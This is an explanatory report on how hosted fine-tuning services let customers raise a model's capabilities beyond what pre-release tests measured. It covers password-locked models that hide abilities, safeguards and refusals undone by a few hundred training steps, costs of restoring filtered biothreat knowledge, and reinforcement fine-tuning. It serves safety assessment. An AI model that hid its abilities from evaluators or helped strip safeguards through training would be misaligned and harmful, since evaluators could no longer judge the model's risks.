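# Opening fine-tuning access to frontier models as a reason to reassess their risks

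## What a customer can change in a hosted model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a smaller set of data. Several companies sell it as a service for models that stay on the companies' own computers. The customer supplies examples or a scoring rule, the company runs the training, and the customer gets to use a version of the model that nobody else has. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opened such a service for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023, and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It added GPT-4o in August 2024 and the reasoning model o4-mini in May 2025. OpenAI has been closing the service in stages since May 2026, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon still sell theirs.

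Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it and choose safeguards based on the results. Fine-tuning services matter for AI safety because they let customers change the model after those tests. Whether the developer's judgement still holds for the fine-tuned model depends on how much the customer was able to change.

### Weights, post-training and refusals

A large language model computes its output using billions of numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Much of the model's knowledge of languages, programming or chemistry comes from this stage. In post-training, they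 turn the predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. They also train reasoning models such as o4-mini on problems with checkable solutions, and these models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

During post-training, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for the synthesis of a nerve agent. This makes a harmful answer unlikely, but it does not reliably remove the chemistry from the weights. A model may therefore be able to give an answer that it refuses to give, and further training can change either its capabilities or its refusals.

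### How the service works

A customization service lets customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. A customer's training starts from the released model, called the base model, and produces a tuned model.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes the procedure. The customer prepares a file with one training example per line, uploads it, and creates a job that names a base model, the file and a training method. OpenAI's systems run the training and update the weights. The tuned model gets an identifier, which the customer uses in ordinary requests in place of a base model's name. OpenAI also keeps usable copies of the model from the end of each of the last three passes through the data, in case the final version has merely memorised the examples. A customer can also start a new job from a tuned model.

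Fine-tuning a hosted model requires little data or money. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced access for every paying developer at $25 per million training tokens. At that price, one pass over a hundred examples of a thousand tokens each costs $2.50.

Because the developer keeps the weights, it also keeps a good deal of control. OpenAI screens training files, tests tuned models automatically and can withdraw them from use.

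### Three ways to train, and two alternatives

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the customer provides a file that pairs each prompt with the answer the model should give. Training raises the probability of each token in that answer. OpenAI recommends SFT for classification, nuanced translation and output in a fixed format. The customer must already have the right answers. Experts can write them, or the customer can collect them from a larger model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

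In preference fine-tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt, one better and one worse, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The customer doesn't have to write an ideal answer, so the method suits qualities such as tone, where people can often say which of two answers they prefer without being able to write the ideal one. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI launched preference fine-tuning in December 2024, using an algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

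In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or model that scores answers. The base model answers the prompts, and the service trains it on those answers to make the high-scoring ones more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains. Microsoft (2026) illustrates the difference from supervised training with a question about the capital of France. In a supervised file, "Paris" is the assistant's reply, and the model trains on that text. In a reinforcement file, the conversation stops at the question, and "Paris" is in a separate field, which the grader uses to score the model's own answers.

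All three methods change the weights. A customer can also steer the model without changing the weights by writing instructions, and perhaps a few sample answers, into the prompt, but the effect lasts only while that text is in the input. OpenAI gave as one reason to fine-tune that a training file can hold far more examples than a single prompt. It capped reinforcement fine-tuning jobs at 50,000 examples.

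Downloading open weights gives the customer much more freedom than prompting or a customization service. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can train it by any method on any data, and the developer can neither inspect the training nor take the model back. In a November 2025 indicator, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 as fully released. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards (protections built to survive further training) on any of them. OpenAI had also published the weights of two models below its frontier, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A customization service falls between prompting and open weights. The customer changes the weights, but only with the methods and base models on offer and with data that the developer can read.

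### Capability assessments and thresholds

In a capability assessment, a developer tests a model and judges whether it could enable severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. Testers ask the model expert-level questions, give it long practical tasks and have specialists probe it by hand. They then compare the results with one or more capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter filters on use, restrictions on who gets access or better protection of the weights against theft. Developers usually define a threshold by what the model would let somebody do. A biology threshold, for example, might be that the model substantially helps people without specialist training turn a known pathogen into a weapon. If a model reaches none of the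 thresholds, the developer can release it with ordinary precautions.

An assessment describes a particular model under particular test conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 40 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and the developer's threshold is 60. If some customer could train it up to 65 through the service, the score of 40 is still correct for the base model, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to open the service. That decision requires an estimate of the reachable capability, which is the best performance on a task that a customer could obtain through any training the service allows. Reachable capability depends on the strength of the base model and on the permitted methods and data. Who may use the service affects a different part of the risk, the likelihood that someone with bad intentions gets to try.

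### Who offers what in late 2026

In November 2025, the developers differed most in how strong a model they let customers fine-tune. In its comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute used Gemini 2.5 Pro to represent Google, GPT-5 for OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic. It found that Google allowed supervised fine-tuning of five Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro, on its cloud platform, Vertex AI. OpenAI's self-serve customers could tune only the weaker GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. Anthropic's customers could tune only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock.

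Google's and Anthropic's fine-tuning offers both seem to have lasted into 2026. In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, a May article for the software company Tessl, Sawers (2026) wrote that enterprise customers could still tune Gemini on Vertex AI and Claude on Bedrock. He did not say which versions, so the list of base models for these two is a year old and may well have changed.

Microsoft sells training of OpenAI's models through its own platform, Foundry, and has expanded the range it offers. Muralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, announced general availability in September 2025 and said customers could start with just 100 samples. In April 2026 Microsoft began offering o4-mini training at lower prices from 13 cloud regions. The following month it listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as "gated GA",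 which usually means a finished product for approved customers. For older models, davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, said that current customers could keep training both. Microsoft has also added four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, though anyone can already train those elsewhere.

Amazon gives customers access to earlier stages of a model's development than other providers do. Its cloud division, AWS, offers the usual fine-tuning methods for its Nova models. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Nova Forge SDK, a seamless way to customize Nova models*, which appears to reproduce an AWS announcement, lists supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock. It lists both methods and preference tuning on SageMaker, the AWS platform for training models. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) describes a service that gives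 customers more control. They can start from checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of a Nova model, taken from pre-training, a middle phase or post-training. They can also mix their own data with data curated by Amazon, and run reinforcement fine-tuning with scoring functions in their own environment.

The early checkpoints matter for safety because refusals come largely from post-training. A customer who starts from a pre-training checkpoint presumably gets a model with little or no refusal training, and so has less to undo than one who starts from a finished assistant. AWS supplies a toolkit that customers can use to add their own safety guardrails.

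Access to Nova Forge is more restricted than access to ordinary Nova tuning. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, a customer must request a subscription and wait for the Nova team to approve it. VentureBeat reported that Nova 2 Lite was the only base model available at launch, with other Nova 2 models to follow. Nova Forge is still a hosted service in the sense used here because, according to the software vendor WorkOS, customers do not receive the raw weights and can run the resulting model only on Bedrock.

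The table gives the latest date for which there is evidence of each offer.

| Service | Base models | Methods | Who can train | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-serve | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Approved customers | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini | Reinforcement | Generally available | Microsoft, April 2026 |
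| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Not specified | Current customers | davevoutila, February 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite | Supervised | Enterprise customers | Models: Future of Life Institute, November 2025. Service still open: Sawers, May 2026 |
| Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | Enterprise customers | Model: Future of Life Institute, November 2025. Service still open: Sawers, May 2026 |
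| Amazon Nova, standard | Nova models | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | No Forge subscription needed | HKU SPACE, undated |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova 2 Lite at launch | Training from early checkpoints, supervised, reinforcement | Customers with an approved subscription | AWS, December 2025 |

### How OpenAI is closing its service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July 2026, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It says the remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

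Existing tuned models will keep running for a short time after the training service closes. OpenAI promises to keep each one available until its base model is "deprecated". *Deprecations* applies that word from the day OpenAI announces a model's retirement, but OpenAI makes clear elsewhere in its documentation that tuned models remain available until the base model's later shutdown date. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, that date is 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a model on the last possible day will therefore have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer, which it says it may do in some cases.

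Reinforcement fine-tuning is very probably no longer available. OpenAI's self-serve service only ever supported it for one base model, o4-mini. In April 2026 OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and its *Deprecation notice* gave customers the same date. By mid-November o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, as one would expect if the shutdown had gone ahead, but the company's changelog has no entry confirming it.

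OpenAI has given a commercial reason for the closure. Sawers and NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* both quote an email to developers in which OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted passage does not mention safety. OpenAI cited reliability and a simpler choice for developers as its reasons for retiring o4-mini and other older models.

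OpenAI had stopped expanding the service some time before the closure. It recorded no fine-tuning launches after June 2025, when preference tuning came to the GPT-4.1 family. It never added GPT-5 or its successors, up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, to the self-serve list. The strongest OpenAI model in the table is GPT-5, and Microsoft, not OpenAI, offers it.

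## Capabilities that supervised fine-tuning brings within reach

Reachable capability is a maximum over training jobs. To define it, fix a task, a scoring method and the test conditions, such as the tools the model gets and the effort testers put into prompts. Let $J$ be the set of training jobs that the service permits. A chain of jobs, each starting from the tuned model that the last one produced, counts as one member of $J$, and so does no training at all. The reachable capability of a base model $M$ on the task is then

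$$R(M) = \max_{j \in J} \, s(M_j)$$

where $M_j$ is the tuned model that job $j$ produces and $s(M_j)$ is its score. The released model's score, $s(M)$, is the value for no training, so $R(M)$ can equal it but never fall below it.

Most customers' jobs have no bearing on $R(M)$. If ten thousand customers train for tone and one trains for virology, the virology job probably sets the value for virology. A developer can't measure $R(M)$ directly, because it can't run every permitted job. Each job it runs gives a lower bound. To argue that no other job would do much better, the developer has to rely on an understanding of what fine-tuning can and can't do.

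Part of the gap between a model's score and its ability exists before any fine-tuning. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. This definition of possession deliberately excludes abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, which are the ones a customization service adds to the risk.

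*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail a question as originally worded but answer a paraphrase of it correctly. The gap between original and paraphrased questions was smaller in stronger models but did not disappear. Some of the gap is probably luck, since a model that is guessing gets more chances to be right when it sees several paraphrases.

### Eliciting, teaching and removing refusals

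Suppose a base model fails a set of questions about growing viruses in cell culture. Its pre-training may have covered the material, but the model answers at the level of a school textbook. In that case, fine-tuning on a few expert answers could elicit the knowledge. If pre-training lacked the material, the customer has to supply it in the fine-tuning data. The model may also refuse to answer, and training on compliant answers makes it stop refusing.

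Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before tuning, so the base model's score may not distinguish them. The resources the customer needs can still differ enormously. A latent ability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, while an absent one requires the customer to supply more information.

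They propose to measure how much usable information a training run writes into the weights. Before each update, one records the model's loss on the next training example. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In base 2, it is also the number of bits needed to send that answer to someone with an identical copy of the model. The excess description length (EDL) adds up how far these losses exceed the finished model's average loss on fresh examples:

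$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \,\right]$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th prompt and answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model's weights just before it trains on them, and $\theta^*$ is the final weights. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the losses on four successive examples are 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the finished model averages 1 bit. The EDL is 5 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 7 bits, all from the first two examples. One would expect a pattern like this if the model already had the ability, whereas teaching it a large body of facts should keep adding to the EDL for thousands of examples. An early drop in loss isn't proof of elicitation, though, because models also learn the format of the answers early on. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, and refer to a companion paper for experiments.

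If a test counts refusals as failures, removing refusals will raise the score without making the model more capable. Developers can avoid mistaking this increase for a new capability by testing a helpful-only model, an internal version trained to comply with requests. Further training can easily remove refusals and similar safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards survive further training and found that several hundred training steps or fewer could consistently undo them. Even training on harmless data can remove safeguards.

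When a real model starts to answer dangerous questions after fine-tuning, it is often impossible to tell whether the training exposed knowledge that was still in the weights or put back knowledge that had been removed.

### Recovering a hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues got around this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in open models of about seven billion parameters. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model imitated the poor solutions of Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model on good solutions, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

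On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the capability. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written solution gives the model more to learn from than a single-letter answer, and is harder to memorise.

Poor demonstrations limited the recovery. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level. Narrow demonstrations were less of a limit, since 512 examples from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas about as well as a mixed sample did. Training the model on a subject that the researchers had not locked did little to unlock it. If the same holds for dangerous abilities, a customer would need some examples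 from the right field but could leave out the most incriminating ones.

Unlocking a model with a single demonstration is probably a best case. The researchers locked most of the models through fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. In a toy experiment with much smaller models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The researchers had also deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the models, so it may have been easier to bring out than a naturally hidden ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that password-locked models have proved easy to unlock by prompting as well as training. Unlocking them is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning would bring out abilities that are harder to elicit.

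The experiments support fine-tuning as a way for developers to look for latent abilities, as long as they have good demonstrations. Those become harder to produce as models improve. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations, tuning on those demonstrations may fail to bring it out. Scoring the model's own answers can then help, but in their experiments this worked only when the locked model already got some answers right.

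### Adding knowledge that the model lacks

Teaching models new facts through a hosted service was difficult in 2024. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested three OpenAI models and two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models through the companies' own services. They trained the models on questions and answers about recent news, invented people, revised medical guidelines and renamed programming functions, for up to 30 passes through the data. They then tested the models on changed versions of the questions.

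OpenAI's models could repeat the news answers and the facts about invented people almost perfectly. On reworded questions, their average accuracy fell to 73% for news and 48% for the invented people. The models were worse still at using the facts. One had learned that an invented person weighed 189 pounds, yet answered "No" when asked if that person weighed more than 150. Tuning improved results on such questions by at most seven percentage points. Replacing existing knowledge was harder than adding to it, and OpenAI's models averaged only 10% on programming tasks that required the new function names.

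A more capable base model did not necessarily learn better. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 89% of the reworded questions about invented people, while the larger GPT-4o correctly answered 19%. The study's average for new knowledge was 37%, partly because the Gemini models learned almost nothing. Wu and colleagues mostly used the services' default settings and taught between 50 and 150 facts at a time. Their results show what an ordinary customer could expect in 2024, but a determined one might have done better.

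O'Brien and colleagues tried far more persistently to teach models missing knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, so they controlled the whole training history. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The stronger of the two filters removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself considered dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

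The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. By the researchers' comparison, safeguards added in post-training had withstood less than a tenth as much tuning.

The computing cost of such an attack is modest. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 305 million tokens would cost about $7,600 at OpenAI's 2024 price. The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can also read that data.

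These were small models, weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests covered factual recall. A different attack might have restored more knowledge. Filtering also failed to stop the models from using dangerous information placed in the prompt. When the researchers combined such passages with fine-tuning, every defence they tested failed. A gap in a model's knowledge is therefore a much weaker limit on what customers can get from it if they can also give it documents or a search tool.

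Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, went well beyond ordinary fine-tuning to add knowledge of US case law. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), Harvey first tried prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. OpenAI then worked with Harvey to train a custom model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, more than 30 times the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. OpenAI changed every step of training, from an intermediate phase on legal material to post-training with feedback from lawyers. It reported 83% more factual responses and said that lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

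That result is hard to interpret as a measure of added knowledge. OpenAI did not give the rates of factual responses, and the lawyers' feedback may have improved the style of the answers as well as their content. The preferences were relative to GPT-4, and OpenAI gave no figures for GPT-4 with retrieval. Still, the case shows why the definition of $J$ matters. OpenAI's self-serve customers could not order this kind of training, so it did not count towards their reachable capability. Amazon's Nova Forge lets approved customers train from intermediate checkpoints, so its developers have to consider a wider set of jobs.

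### What the Cosine and Distyl scores measure

OpenAI promoted fine-tuning for GPT-4o with two customers' benchmark results. The software company Cosine built an assistant called Genie around a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Genie scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and 30.08% on the full SWE-bench, where the previous best was 19.27%. The other customer, Distyl, scored 71.83% on BIRD-SQL, a test of turning plain-language questions into working database queries.

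Both figures combine the effect of tuning with that of the surrounding software. An assistant like Genie typically supplies files to the model, runs commands and lets the model correct its mistakes. Cosine trained the model on examples of software engineers at work, and also on the format that code changes must have before a program can apply them. The improvement could therefore reflect better software, coding ability the model already had or fewer badly formatted answers. A score for untuned GPT-4o inside Genie would have isolated the contribution of tuning, but OpenAI did not publish one.

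Distyl published more detail in *The Death of Schema Linking?* (Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024), which describes software that adds explanations of the database, generates several queries, keeps the most consistent result and repairs queries that fail. The researchers tuned GPT-4o on samples from a pool of 500 training questions, and tested three models with and without this software on a sample from BIRD's development set.

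| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with Distyl's software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tuned | 59.18% | 67.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untuned | 57.82% | 60.54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, untuned | 53.74% | 59.18% |

The software added about eight percentage points to tuned GPT-4o's score. The table omits untuned GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how much the tuning added. Tuning probably helped, because an earlier experiment in the same paper compared twelve models, including both versions of GPT-4o, and Maamari and colleagues took only the best three forward, which included the tuned version but not the untuned one. When every model was given exactly the database columns it needed, the best scored about 14 points higher than the worst, so tuning can't have added more than that in this setting.

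Tuned GPT-4o's lead over Gemini without the software is also tiny. All the percentages in the table are consistent with a sample of 147 questions, which would make the lead two questions. Distyl also chose each new batch of training examples by studying the tuned model's failures on the development set, which the table's questions came from, and this may have inflated the tuned model's scores. The 71.83% is a more trustworthy measure of the whole system because BIRD's organisers ran the system on separate test questions.

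Extra information in the prompt can raise these scores substantially without any training. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites BIRD results in which GPT-4's score rose from 34.88% to 54.89% when it received hints about the data and the terms in the question.

A developer can use a mixed score as a lower bound on what a customer with good engineers can achieve. But customers can build software around the untuned model too, so to decide whether to open fine-tuning, the developer needs the difference between $R(M)$ and $s(M)$ measured with the same software.

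### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare tuning, prompting and software on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. They call any technique that improves a model after its initial training a post-training enhancement. To find an enhancement's gain, they measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, with and without the enhancement. They then estimate $C'$, the computation needed to train a model that matches the higher score without the enhancement. The gain is $C'/C$. A value of 5 means that the enhancement improved that score as much as using five times the training computation would.

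Toolformer, one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so the fine-tuning gave a gain equivalent to increasing Toolformer's training computation more than 20 times. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations gave a gain of around 10 and used about 2.5% as much computation as training the model. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and many above 20.

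Some of these gains come from prompting and tools. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain above 26 on one benchmark without further training, and Toolformer's results depend on its tools as well as its new weights. The gains from fine-tuning can be very narrow. Training a model to follow instructions, using examples and human preferences, produced a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many other language tests.

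Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results to calculate the gains and ran no experiments of their own. Their estimates are often only lower bounds, and they say they don't have high confidence in each individual figure. The models studied are also several generations old. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so customers have less to gain from adding them. The figures therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a model released in 2026.

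The argument about cost is less tied to particular models. The paper cites an estimate of $50 million for the computation to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01%, which was enough for some of the enhancements, is $5,000. Far more people can afford those amounts than can afford to train a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, with protective measures starting below the level of ability the developer considers dangerous.

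## How reinforcement fine-tuning extends what customers can reach

Greenblatt and colleagues found that the quality of the customer's example answers limits supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning largely removes this limit, because the customer only has to score the model's own answers.

### From sampled answers to new weights

OpenAI's guide describes the training as a loop. For each training prompt, the model writes several answers, the grader scores them, and the service adjusts the weights. The slightly changed model then answers the next prompts. This continues until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. During training, the service also scores the model on a separate set of validation prompts and keeps the three highest-scoring versions.

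The guide's example is a security questionnaire for a fictional company, Copernicus. Each answer has a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. One grader scores the label 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The other grader, GPT-4o, scores the explanation from 0 to 1, using the company's security policy and a marking scheme included in its prompt. Each score makes up half of the total.

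One question asks whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. Its policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the correct label is "needs review". Suppose the model writes the four answers below. The explanation scores follow the guide's marking scheme, and the labels are invented.

| Explanation | Label | Label score | Explanation score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus encrypts stored data, but someone should check data in transit | needs review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
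| Copernicus encrypts data both in transit and in storage | yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Encryption protects all data | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Copernicus does not encrypt data in transit | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guide doesn't name the algorithm that turns these scores into an update. A common one in published research, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. An answer with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

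$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Here the average is 0.34 and the standard deviation 0.39, so the advantages are +1.69, −0.24, −0.56 and −0.88. Training then raises the probability of the first answer, including the reasoning that led to it, and lowers the probability of the other three.

The customer in this example still needed a correct label and a reference explanation for every question, but didn't have to write out the reasoning. Some tasks don't even require a correct answer in advance, because a program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a timetable breaks a rule. A customer who can recognise good work can therefore train a model to do things that the customer can't. Muralidharan suggests starting with tens to hundreds of examples for reinforcement tuning, compared with thousands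 of labelled answers for supervised tuning.

Scores are a poor way to teach facts, though. The questionnaire's training prompts contain only the questions, while the security policy is in the grader's prompt, so the model can learn Copernicus's practices only through trial and error. A pass/fail score provides at most one bit of information per answer, whereas a supervised example can state the fact. A customer who wants to add missing knowledge is probably better off with supervised tuning or a search tool.

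### Why the model needs some success

OpenAI warns that reinforcement fine-tuning can't improve a model with a 0% success rate on the task. If every answer to a prompt scores 0, the average is also 0, so every answer's advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives this for GRPO. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that if no prompt ever produces a success, the weights don't change during training. The same is true of a model that always gets full marks, because its answers all score the same.

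A low success rate is very different from zero. If each answer succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With 16 answers per prompt, that chance is 81.5% for a success rate of 10%, 14.9% for 1% and 1.6% for 0.1%.

Even a 1.6% chance of success per prompt can be enough to start training if the customer has many similar prompts. A thousand prompts with 16 answers each give 16,000 attempts, and about 16 of them should succeed if the success rate per attempt is 0.1%. With the 50,000 prompts OpenAI allowed, one pass would give 800,000 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 100,000 would produce about eight successes. The model might not learn much from so few, but if the updates raise the success rate even slightly, later passes will produce more successes.

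### Rare successes in a developer's tests

A developer that sees no successes in its own tests can't conclude that the success rate is zero. If a model fails a task in all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a customer who trains with 16 answers per prompt would get at least one success on 38% of prompts, which is enough for the model to learn from.

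Suppose instead that the model succeeds once in the 100 attempts. If customers can only use the released model, the developer might reasonably conclude that it is too unreliable to help much. But if customers can also train the model, they may have a success to reinforce. The developer should give that success more weight if a customer could build a grader for the task. Software tests can check a program in seconds, but checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks of skilled work.

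A customer who can check answers might not need to train the model. If the untuned model succeeds 1% of the time, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which the customer can find by checking. Training adds the most when the customer can check practice problems but not the real one. It also helps with long tasks, in which a mistake at any step can ruin the whole attempt.

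### Added or amplified ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at things they could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only improves reliability, pass@1 should rise, but pass@k for large $k$ should stay about the same.

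*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given few attempts, but the base models generally overtook them when given many. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

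| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model might solve a problem in 256 attempts by guessing the final number, so the researchers also read some of the reasoning. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They concluded that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised its success rate at every number of attempts, so this kind of supervised training can take a model past that limit.

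Even in these experiments, pass@256 did not always decline. On MATH500, an easier test, the same model's pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps, then fell to 95.4% after 450.

*ProRL* (2025) argued the opposite, that longer and carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that *ProRL*'s evidence came from tasks the base model did poorly on, particularly puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions.

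*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's released models more thoroughly, with help from four of the researchers behind ProRL. It gave the second ProRL model and its 1.5-billion-parameter base model at least 1,024 attempts at each of about 3,400 questions. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model solved. On a few kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of attempts. Longer training therefore extended the model's reach in places, but the model lost more than it gained overall.

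The gains in reliability were much larger. On a hard graph-colouring task, the base model succeeded on 12% of first attempts and the ProRL model on 96%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues note that a language model ordinarily gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so no correct answer is strictly impossible. A "new" ability is one that was too rare to observe before training, which depends on how many attempts the researchers made. The distinction matters for theories of learning, but a developer deciding whether to open a fine-tuning service should worry about a rise from 12% to 96% whether or not the ability counts as new. If an assessment scores single attempts, reachable capability can rise greatly without any new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense.

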